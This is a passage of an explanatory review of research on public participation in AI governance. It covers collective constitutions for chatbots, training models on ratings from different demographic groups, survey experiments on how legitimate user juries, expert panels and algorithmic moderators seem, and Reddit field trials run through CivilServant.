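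The error rates also combine harmless posts that were flagged with toxic posts that were missed. The published figures by group do not separate the two, so a group whose error rate fell by ten points might have gained mostly in freedom to speak or mostly in protection from abuse. Only a drop in wrongly flagged posts would help the man with the screenshot keep his post.

Suvarna and colleagues released their models for others to use but do not report that any platform has deployed them. Gordon and colleagues tested their juries only on the imaginary platform, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tested its repairs on existing datasets.

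## Experiments that train language models on public input

Unlike a classifier, which labels posts that people have written, a chatbot generates its own answers. Outsiders can contribute to its training at two steps, by helping to choose its principles and by rating its answers, and researchers have tested public input at both.

In the best-known experiment with principles, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they used the results to train a model. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles (the constitution) replaces much of the human feedback that developers usually collect. The model first revises its own answers to fit the principles and learns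 from the revisions. Then a model picks which of two answers better fits a given principle, and these choices become the reward in further training. For example, if a wheelchair user asks for sightseeing advice and only one of two answers mentions step-free access, a principle about accessibility would favour that answer, and training would make similar answers more likely.

### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

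The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. They also had to report that they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot rounds without this filter had drawn too much spam. The sample therefore roughly represented Americans who already followed the subject. The survey company's tools could not balance the sample by race, and Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy. As a result, readers cannot tell what Black or disabled participants in particular wanted.

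Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that this kind of training could not meet (such as having the AI report crimes), which left 275 statements.

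Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Huang and colleagues ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a member of each group agrees with it:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement scores 0.74 if 86% of each group agrees with it. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree, it scores 0.48, even though nearly 80% of all participants are in favour. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70.

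This rule gives a minority that votes as a bloc something close to a veto, but no way to add a principle that only its members care about. It also protects groups defined by shared opinions rather than demographics, so the software would not have detected gay participants as a group if they voted differently from one another on most questions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process offers no formal guarantees and ignores established results about voting. It suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election in which the candidates are values and several can win. Some voting rules for such elections would let a group with a third of the voters choose about a third of the values.

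Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". By their count, about half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. Some of this overlap came from the starting statements. For example, the public principle against endorsing "torture, slavery, or cruelty" closely follows a starting statement that the researchers had adapted from Anthropic's constitution. The public constitution put more weight than Anthropic's on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

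### How the publicly trained model differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the other training data, number of steps and random seeds. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial Anthropic model from 2023, to check that their training had worked.

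| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer. Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent on all four tests, although the difference in harmlessness was just large enough to be statistically significant. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the standard model's advantage was real but small. (The published table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the accompanying text treats a higher score as better.)

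The main difference was in social bias. The BBQ benchmark contains questions that the model cannot answer from the information provided, such as which of two people was forgetful, given only that one is old and the other young. A model that picks the old person is relying on a stereotype. The public model was less biased than the standard model in all nine social categories, with a particularly large difference for disability, and less biased than Claude Instant in six of the nine. Huang and colleagues published these scores as a bar chart without the numbers. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between training runs.

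On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were no closer to one side than the standard model's. They were 2–3 percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal, probably because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. It answered factual questions more readily. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

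The experiment shows that a public process can change a model's behaviour without making it noticeably less capable. It used models many generations behind today's, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on a current one.

### Public authorship or different principles?

The training process uses only the text of the principles, so public authorship can affect the model only by producing a list that Anthropic's staff would not have written. The public constitution had different ideas and more positive wording than Anthropic's. Its editors had also removed repetitions, whereas the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's. Any of these differences could have lowered the bias scores.

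Two further constitutions would help separate these explanations. One would keep Anthropic's ideas but state them in the style of the public list, positively and without repetition. If bias fell as much as with the public list, the style was responsible. For the other, Anthropic's staff would write a new list after being told to stress impartiality and accessibility. If bias again fell as much, the public had supplied a useful emphasis that the company could have reached by itself. Each constitution would need several training runs. Ideally, a different thousand members of the public would also write a list, to show whether the effect recurs.

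No one seems to have run this experiment, but later work suggests how it might turn out. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 185 principles, including some of the statements that participants in the 2023 process most agreed or disagreed with. They had a language model use each principle to choose between two answers, then checked whether its choice matched people's preferences. Positive wording raised the odds of a match by 27%, which would turn a 55% match rate into about 61%. Yet when they trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on Anthropic's principles, it followed specific prohibitions better than broad positive ideals. Its answers beat the untrained model's in 62% of comparisons on caution about medical advice, but in only 25% on putting humanity first. If Anthropic's models behaved the same way, the public constitution's positive wording would have been a disadvantage,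 and its emphasis on impartiality would be the more likely cause of the lower bias. A model that has learned not to take sides should also be less likely to guess which of two people was forgetful.

Kyrychenko and colleagues also found that editing alone can have large effects. They trained a second model on 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles, which they selected statistically to avoid redundancy. Its score for resisting attempts to trick it into breaking its rules rose from 0.58 to 0.68, although no one had added any principles. The people who merge and select the public's statements may therefore influence the model as much as the people who write them.

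Software that does this work has similar influence. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) used two language models to extract principles from the same set of human preferences. The resulting constitutions differed substantially in content but predicted people's choices about equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%, so either could arguably be said to represent those people.

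The questions organisers ask also matter. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) built two constitutions of ten principles each. One came only from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The other drew half its principles from the reasons people gave for such choices and half from survey responses about how AI should behave in general. People comparing ordinary answers seldom think about safety, because most of the answers they see are already safe. Fairness came up in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the survey responses.

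Bell and colleagues then trained the model Mistral-7B on each constitution. Bias scores on BBQ were almost identical, at 0.063 and 0.061 for questions that gave too little information to answer, so broader input does not automatically lower bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the model trained partly on the survey responses made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model. It used no slurs, while 3% of the other model's answers contained them. The researchers classified these answers themselves, and the sample is small, but a gap of 26 points is unlikely to be due to chance. A standard benchmark can therefore miss large changes in behaviour, which may also have happened in the earlier experiment.

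### Leaving the rules to experts

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) asked the public to set objectives and mental health experts to write the rules for achieving them, because people who agree on a goal may still disagree about how to reach it. If someone tells a chatbot that they feel suicidal, nearly everyone wants that person to survive, but few members of the public know which reply would help most.

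The process began with an online discussion among about 300 Americans. GPT-4 turned the most widely supported statements into draft objectives, and seven mental health experts revised them in a two-hour workshop. About 300 more people then voted on the revised versions. The researchers kept an objective if it had the support of more than 75% of all voters and more than 66% in every group they compared, such as age groups, religions and political parties. The final sets of objectives had the support of 96–98% of the public and at least 92% of every group.

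Next, the experts produced between 9 and 27 rules for each of three kinds of conversation, from requests for information to emergencies. They judged whether each rule would help or hinder each objective. A rule's weight was the share of experts who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hinder, averaged over the objectives. Weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. A language model, GPT-4o, then scored how well an answer followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the overall score was the weighted average:

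score = sum of (rule score × rule weight) ÷ sum of rule weights

An answer that follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. It does fairly well because it breaks only the rule that the experts thought less useful.

To test the automatic scores, Konya and colleagues had mental health experts judge how well 65 chatbot answers served the public's objectives. The correlation between the scores and the experts' judgments was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When the experts considered one answer good for the objectives and another bad, the automatic score ranked the good one higher about 96% of the time. This agreement is strong, but the sample was small and covered a single field.

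The test shows that software can apply the experts' rules roughly as experts would. Konya and colleagues suggest using the scores to train models, but they did not train one, so they have no evidence about whether a chatbot's behaviour would improve. They also did not ask the public to judge the 65 answers. The near-unanimous support applies only to the objectives, and an earlier process that asked the public about an actual policy for mental health conversations reached only 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. If so, their method may move some of the disagreement to a stage where the public has no vote. For example, almost everyone might support keeping a suicidal user safe, but people who have been through forced hospitalisation might object to a rule that the chatbot must always urge users to call the emergency services. The process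 gave people with such experience no special role.

### Training on one group's ratings

Most chatbot training relies on people's ratings of answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters whose ratings a developer uses. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair.

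| Groups compared | How their ratings differed | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated answers 18% less toxic | Women's ratings produced answers 3.5 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware | Liberals' ratings produced answers 4.9 points more emotionally aware |
| White and Black participants | Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware | White participants' ratings produced answers 4.6 points more emotionally aware |

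(The differences in ratings come from a regression on an ordered scale, so the percentages probably refer to odds.)

All three differences between the models were statistically significant but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with an untrained model, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. In the experiment with toxicity classifiers trained on the labels of targeted groups, most of the improvement also came from having human labels at all. Ratings also varied a good deal within each group.

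The results do not show that White participants' ratings make better chatbots, because the finished models were scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. But if it rates emotional awareness more as White participants do, a model trained on their ratings will score higher, even if Black users would prefer the one trained on Black participants' ratings. Ali and colleagues did not report asking members of each group which finished model they preferred, so their results show that the choice of raters can change a model, but not that the change serves those raters.

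Ratings also can't train a model to give answers that nobody had the chance to rate. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values. For example, one answer to a request for help with grief might appeal to religious faith and another might be secular. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the English answers from nearly all of the 21 language models tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model generated four answers to the same prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Instructing the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised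 this to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues tried to steer two Llama models towards each of four sets of values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of answers beat the originals only about half the time, as they would by chance, while those fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o supplied the preferences by choosing whichever answer better fitted a given value, and it also judged the results, so the test shows what models can learn, not what any real group taught them. Still, it exposes a weakness in consultations that ask people to rate a model's existing answers, because participants cannot choose an option that the organisers have left out. Residents at the New Haven meeting faced the same limit when they could only vote for or against a health clinic. Zhang and colleagues have since released 233,319 comparisons, made by 3,603 paid annotators choosing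 between more varied answers.

### One model for people who disagree

The 2023 constitution and *Chain of Alignment* dealt with disagreement mostly by leaving out disputed statements. The remaining principles are popular, but they give the model no guidance on questions that divide people. Developers who train on ratings have to handle disagreement more directly. In Ali and colleagues' study, participants disagreed in about 85% of cases, and the researchers compared five ways of combining conflicting toxicity ratings.

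| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −24.2 points |
| Average rating for each answer | −22.9 points |
| Majority rating | −15.8 points |
| First person's rating only | −14.6 points |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −3.9 points |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, because keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings as keeping one per answer, and requiring unanimity discarded most of the answers. But averaging also leaves only one rating per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all. Unlike a majority rating, an average still reflects a lone objection. This supports their conclusion, at least for toxicity, where a minority's objection usually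 pushes towards caution. The same method could work against a minority that wants more freedom to use a reclaimed slur.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording disagreement in the constitution. A panel would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's version alongside the main one, with a note of who supports it and why. To qualify, a disagreement would have to persist after informed discussion, come from an identifiable group and concern values rather than facts. The model might then describe both positions, use the main version by default and the minority's in certain settings, or refer the question to a person. Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only with simulated participants. The constitution remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long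 as 75% of the panel's members acted in good faith. The researchers have not trained a model on such a document, so it is unclear how well a model could follow one.

If a model gives everyone the same answers, a change that suits one group may harm another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train two models to better match the views of the five demographic profiles each had matched worst. Neither model improved significantly for those profiles overall. The average effect on the other 58 profiles was also small, but the five profiles that one model, Bielik, matched worst went from all American to all elderly Chinese. For one group of Chinese men over 65, the gap between Bielik's answers and their own more than tripled.

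Fine-tuning a model for a particular culture may not make it represent even that culture's members better. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how well the answers of models that developers had fine-tuned for German or Mexican culture matched the spread of opinion within demographic subgroups in various countries. The German versions did better than the originals in 42.5% of comparisons and worse in 49.7%, and the Mexican versions did better in 40.8% and worse in 48.5%. Among subgroups of Germans, German fine-tuning improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons, and Mexican fine-tuning did no better among Mexicans.

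## Survey experiments on whether participation makes decisions more acceptable

The experiments on labelling and training show that a system can behave differently when other people supply the judgments, but not whether anyone would find its decisions easier to accept. To study acceptance, researchers usually describe a decision to survey respondents and vary who made it. Suppose 1,000 people see the man's screenshot of the slur and learn that Facebook removed it. A random half read that an algorithm made the decision, and the other half read that a jury of users did. Everyone rates how fair and trustworthy the decision-maker is. Since the post and the outcome are the same, any difference in average ratings beyond chance comes from the description of the decision-maker.

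### User juries, experts, contractors and algorithms

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, compared decisions attributed to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of Facebook users. They used nine real Facebook posts that might count as incitement, hate speech or misinformation, nearly all chosen because they had sharply divided people in an earlier survey. The 93 participants were US Facebook users recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each saw four decisions, one from each type of decision-maker, with the post and the outcome (left up or removed) chosen at random. Participants learned only afterwards that the researchers had invented the decisions.

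After each decision, participants answered five questions on five-point scales: how satisfied they were with the decision, how much they trusted the decision-maker, how fair it was, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. Pan and colleagues added up the answers, so two totals could differ by at most 20 points.

The researchers expected juries to do best, because jurors are independent of the company and represent its users. Instead, expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, so juries and algorithms scored almost the same. Experts also scored about one point higher than contractors, but in a sample this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, nevertheless lists the gap between experts and contractors as a finding.

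At the end, participants named the most and least trustworthy and impartial of the four. Some named more than one.

| Decision-maker | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractors | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

About 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody would vet them properly. One participant complained that randomly chosen jurors "could be just about anybody". Participants trusted the experts although the survey included very little information about who the experts were.

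### How much agreement with the decision matters

Pan and colleagues also asked participants whether each post should have stayed up, and scored on a five-point scale how well the decision matched their view. Each step towards agreement added about 1.9 points to the legitimacy score. The difference between complete disagreement and complete agreement was about 7.4 points, four times the largest difference between decision-makers. On these estimates, replacing a user jury with an expert panel would therefore make up for slightly less than one step of disagreement. Participants would rate a jury whose decision they completely agreed with nearly six points higher than an expert panel whose decision they completely disagreed with.

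Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analysed each of the five questions separately, so the question about satisfaction with the decision, which naturally depends on agreeing with it, does not explain the result.

Pan and colleagues found no sign that juries reconcile people to decisions they dislike. If juries did, disagreeing with a decision should lower a jury's score less than it lowers the other decision-makers' scores. Instead, the effect of agreement was similar for all four decision-makers and, if anything, slightly larger for juries than for contractors. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from juries.

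### Which lay juries people prefer

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to suppose that they disagreed with a panel's decision about whether to label online content "harmfully misleading". The polling company YouGov matched the sample to the national population. Each respondent rated 20 panels from 1 to 7 on questions adapted from Pan and colleagues, and chose between them in pairs. The researchers randomly varied who sat on each panel, how many members it had, whether lay members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether members discussed the content.

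The table shows average ratings, calculated from the published regression, for the most basic version of each panel. These panels had three members who did not discuss the content, and their lay members had not taken a test.

| Decision-maker | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
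| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Respondents rated decisions by the head of the company as no more legitimate than a coin flip. They also rated a representative jury as more legitimate than a jury of the platform's users, which is the kind Pan and colleagues had tested.

Lay juries scored higher with 30 members instead of three, with the test, and with discussion. With all three, a nationally representative jury scored 4.21 and a politically balanced one 4.15, about the same as subject experts who did not talk to one another. Experts who discussed the content scored slightly higher, at about 4.33, but in the paired choices respondents picked the best lay juries as often as the best expert panels. Juries of 3,000 members did no better than juries of 30. A jury of 3,000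 without discussion is the closest thing in the experiment to a public vote, so people may not find a decision more acceptable just because thousands of others took part.

Republicans rated the best lay juries higher than the best expert panels, Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally. The parties rated lay juries similarly and disagreed mainly about the experts, whom Republicans trusted less. Yet Republicans also rated lay juries higher when jurors had to pass a test, so they seem to doubt who the experts are more than expertise itself. A company that wants acceptance from both parties might therefore do better with a large, qualified lay jury than the overall averages suggest.

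The choice of decision-maker mattered more in Martel and colleagues' experiment, where having experts decide instead of an algorithm raised the score by 20% of the scale's range, compared with 9% in Pan and colleagues' earlier study. One likely reason is that Martel and colleagues showed no actual posts or decisions, so respondents had nothing else to judge and paid more attention to a panel's size and qualifications than people who have just seen a racist post left up. Even so, the best panels scored only just above the scale's midpoint of 4. A good process seems to move people who dislike a decision from mildly disapproving to roughly neutral.

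### Attitudes to AI moderators

Algorithms did poorly in both surveys, even though half of Pan and colleagues' participants considered them the most impartial of the four. Many participants doubted that software could understand context. Among those who trusted the algorithm most, some attached conditions, such as outside checks or a right of appeal to a human. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one, although the gap could be reduced.

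These attitudes may have changed. Martel and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2023, before large language models took over much of Meta's reviewing, and told respondents only that the decision came from a "computer algorithm". Martel and colleagues mention a study in which people who had debated a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 came to trust AI more. But trust could fall if people learn that AI also handles their appeals.

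### What the surveys leave out about affected communities

The surveys compared experts with ordinary users and with samples of the public. Neither included a jury of the people whom the content targets, so they cannot show whether Americans would accept, for example, a panel of gay users judging posts that quote anti-gay slurs.

In a student thesis on court juries, Freitag (2023) found that people saw juries made up mostly of one race as less fair, whatever the defendant's race. They saw mostly White juries as less fair than mostly Black ones, and racially mixed juries as the fairest. If the same holds online, outsiders might see a panel drawn only from the targeted group as biased, even if its members know the most about the slur. A mixed panel might look fairer, but its other members can outvote those from the targeted group.

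It is also unclear how members of affected groups rate the usual decision-makers. About 3% of Pan and colleagues' participants were Black, or roughly three people. Martel and colleagues had a much larger sample but focused on differences between political parties. Average ratings can hide differences between groups, because groups have different experiences of moderation. Earlier research cited by Chen and Lee found that both algorithms and users disproportionately flagged posts about personal experiences of racism, and that it weakened Black users' sense of belonging to see such posts suppressed. People with that experience might well distrust a jury of ordinary users more than the average respondent does.

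### What jurors think of juries

People who serve on a jury tend to like it more than people who only read about one. In 2020 Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang introduced the "digital jury", an experimental design with five stages: selecting jurors, briefing them, presenting the case, reaching agreement and enforcing the outcome. They recruited 82 people to moderate posts in groups of six and compared three procedures. In the first, participants only saw the platform's decision and the reasons for it. In the second, they voted without discussion. In the third, they talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting.

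Participants rated the juries higher than the platform's procedure for legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not for efficacy. Of the three procedures, 55% of participants liked the platform's least. They rated the jury that discussed higher for care than the one that only voted. They disagreed about whether a jury's verdict should bind the platform or only advise it.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that expert panels rated higher than juries, because the two studies asked different people about different things. Fan and Zhang compared juries with an opaque company process, not with an expert panel, and their respondents were the jurors. Jurors help choose the verdict, so they probably agree with it more often than bystanders would, and some of their approval may come from getting the outcome they wanted.

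In *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, Micek and Solovey (2024) built a working digital jury and repeated part of the earlier study with politically active Reddit users. The jurors, 19 liberals and 12 conservatives, worked in small groups with people who shared their politics and had six minutes to reach a unanimous verdict on each case. Both sides generally thought the process was fair and were satisfied with the verdicts. Conservatives were less inclined to call the process a legitimate use of a platform's power, though the difference was not statistically significant, and some of them objected to any regulation of online speech.

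Liberal juries removed six posts and conservative juries two, while Reddit's moderators had removed 76 and 72 from the same collections, though the jurors reviewed only half of each collection. The design favoured leaving posts up, because a post stayed up whenever jurors failed to agree. Whether the juries removed too little or the moderators too much depends on what the rules should have been, and eight jurors complained that the rules were unclear.

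Another 24 people then spent two weeks reading feeds moderated by either the juries or Reddit's moderators. The two groups gave similar ratings of how toxic the posts were and how much they agreed with them, and showed no sign of knowing who had moderated their feed. Micek and Solovey conclude that users would find either system acceptable. That conclusion is too strong, because one of the groups they compared had only three people. The readers also did not judge the juries' legitimacy, because they did not know that a jury had been involved.

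Acceptance might also depend on whether juries treat similar cases alike. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested juries' consistency in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by changing jurors' pseudonyms, so that people who had deliberated together did not recognise each other when they met again. Micek and Solovey cite the study as evidence that online juries can be consistent.

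### Taking part and losing

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". Citizens' assemblies, in which a varied group of citizens discusses an issue face to face, are one way to seek it, but they often have room for only 100–200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve some of the benefits of these assemblies in a cheaper online process.

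Fulay and colleagues assigned 181 Americans to a 45-minute spoken interview, an interactive display, both or neither. In the interview, an AI system asked participants about their lives and their views on work. The display then showed where other participants stood on a proposal, with recordings of them describing relevant experiences. Everyone voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and the announced decision always went against the participant's vote.

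The display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, and people's sense of understanding the decision by 0.77. Its effect on their willingness to abide by the result was smaller (0.34) and less certain. Support for the proposals themselves barely changed. People seem to have accepted the decisions more readily without coming to agree with them, which is what losers' consent requires.

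The interview, by contrast, made people feel more heard but did not significantly raise their trust. It also appeared to weaken the effect of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. One of them said that when a vote went the right way "they must have listened", but that a defeat would feel like not being heard. Asking people for their views may therefore raise their expectations and make an unwelcome decision more disappointing.

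This complicates the case for participation, because trust rose most among people who heard other people's reasons but had not been interviewed themselves. The comparison also somewhat favored the display, because people without it saw only the proposal and then a page with the majority vote, the decision and a brief justification. A fuller written explanation might have achieved some of the same effect.

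Parts of this may not carry over to content moderation. A vote on the minimum wage has many losers, who can see that they were in the minority, while the removal of a post singles out one person. An assembly can also spend a long time on one question, but a platform has to decide about millions of posts. Most people affected by an assembly's recommendations never attended it, which puts them in the same position as Martel and colleagues' respondents, who thought well of a representative jury of 30 that discussed its decisions.

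### Acceptance without influence

The same experiment raises a serious objection to using acceptance as a measure of success. Trust rose even though the participants' votes could not change the result. The researchers had fixed it in advance and selected which profiles to display so that most people would appear to oppose the participant's view. They had a good scientific reason for this, but a company could put its users through the same process as a sham consultation and report the same rise in trust. The man with the screenshot might then stop complaining while the classifier kept deleting posts like his, and the company would have less reason to fix it.

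Defenders of fair procedure can reply that acceptance matters even when the decision stays the same. Any rule on quoted slurs will disappoint somebody, such as people who never want to see the word, but people can accept a rule they dislike if they think the rule-maker gave them a fair hearing. Pan and colleagues cite research showing that a chance to express one's views makes a procedure seem fairer whatever the outcome, and that merely knowing about this right can help. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites studies that link perceived fairness to support for moderation decisions and to following a community's norms. The link with norm-following is a correlation, so it may arise partly because people who already like the rules find it easier to follow them and to call them fair.

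The reply is convincing when the process is fair, because even people who lose have a good reason to accept a decision that the hearing could have changed. People who accept a decision after a staged hearing have been misled, and their trust may not last if they find out. A legitimacy score can't distinguish the two cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of how the company made the decision, such as a draft from before the hearing. Staged hearings may not help companies much anyway, since agreement with the outcome mattered much more to Pan and colleagues' participants than who had decided.

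### Why a real removal is different

Nearly everyone in these surveys was a bystander. Pan and colleagues chose bystanders deliberately, because an institution's legitimacy depends on the wider public and most users are never involved in a moderation dispute. But bystanders lose nothing when a stranger's post is removed, even if they disagree with the removal, whereas the person who wrote it may lose an audience, an argument or an account, and will usually start out disagreeing. Micek and Solovey cite a survey of Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed, in which most disagreed with the removal and several were confused or angry. The outcome effect is probably larger for these users than for bystanders, though vignettes can't measure how much larger.

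Survey respondents also receive information that users seldom have. They are told who made the decision, and Martel and colleagues' respondents also saw the size of the jury and its members' qualifications. On Reddit, moderators gave no feedback on 69% of the removals examined in another study that Micek and Solovey cite. A user whose post is removed without explanation cannot credit a jury with deliberating carefully, and may assume that an algorithm removed the post.

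Attitudes may also change with experience. Pan and colleagues' participants saw one decision from each decision-maker, while a regular user might see dozens over several years and learn which decision-makers make mistakes. Survey answers may not predict whether people will obey the rules, appeal or leave the platform. Martel and colleagues propose testing whether juries reduce complaints and reposting of misleading content, which would require a platform where juries make real decisions.

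## Field studies of systems in which users make the decisions

Some platforms already let users make moderation decisions. Volunteer moderators write and enforce many of the rules in Reddit's communities, called subreddits. Contributors to Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) decide which posts carry a correction. Users of the Chinese video site Bilibili vote on whether comments break its rules.

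The evidence about these systems varies in strength. On Reddit, researchers and moderators have run randomised trials, which use chance to decide which discussions get a new treatment. Research on Community Notes includes a few randomised results and many quasi-experimental ones, which compare behaviour before and after an event the researchers did not control, such as the appearance of a note. Research on Bilibili is descriptive, so it can show how the system works but not its effects. Even the randomised trials test a practice that volunteers chose, not whether volunteers choose better than a company would.

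### Reddit communities that test their own rules

Companies often test two versions of an advertisement on different users, but volunteer moderators had no tool for running such experiments until J. Nathan Matias, then a doctoral student at MIT, developed one with help from Merry Mou. Citizens and Technology Lab's *CivilServant* (2025) explains that moderators give a software account permission to act in their community. The account detects new discussions, assigns each one at random to a treatment or control group, and posts a message in those in the treatment group. It also records what happens next, such as which comments the moderators remove. The researchers then analyse the records and report the results to the community.

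CivilServant's *Reddit Mods*, a call for communities to repeat earlier trials, allowed moderators to stop an experiment at any time. It also required them to agree on the design with the researchers, help interpret the results and be open with their members throughout. Moderators and researchers planned the next 25 to 100 studies together at the project's first summit, according to CivilServant's *Gathering the Custodians of the Internet*. Matias told an audience in 2017 that some communities refused to take part and others argued over the design, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Nathan Matias on The Social impact of real-time algorithm decisions* (2017).

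Moderators can choose the question, reject the design and decide what to do about the result. This is more power than a consultation usually gives, and it puts them near "delegated power" on Arnstein's ladder. Ordinary members can discuss the results but do not make these decisions.

In *CivilServant*, Matias and Mou (2018) studied two of these experiments and the public debriefings that followed. They found that the results informed moderators' practices, community policies and further experiments by other communities and by platforms. Such changes are easy to trace because the people who asked the question also control the rule. However, the evidence covers only two cases and comes from the researchers who ran the experiments.

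Communities that join trials are also volunteers. Post Guidance is a Reddit feature that shows people a community's rules while they draft a post. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a trial of the feature with 97,616 users in 33 subreddits. Moderators either signed up or accepted an invitation from Reddit employees, who helped some of them improve their rules. Moderators who don't care about evidence, or who get on badly with their members, probably rarely take part in such research.

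### Posting the rules in r/science

CivilServant's best-known trial took place in 2016 in r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. In the month before the trial, the moderators removed roughly 52% of newcomers' comments. They wanted to know whether displaying the rules would make newcomers comply or scare them away.

For 29 days, the software placed a message at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The message warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The moderators adjusted their own tools so that they could not tell which discussions had the message. This mattered because a comment counted as following the rules if the moderators left it up.

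*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) covers 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. It reports that posting the rules made a newcomer's comment about 8 percentage points more likely to follow them and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average.

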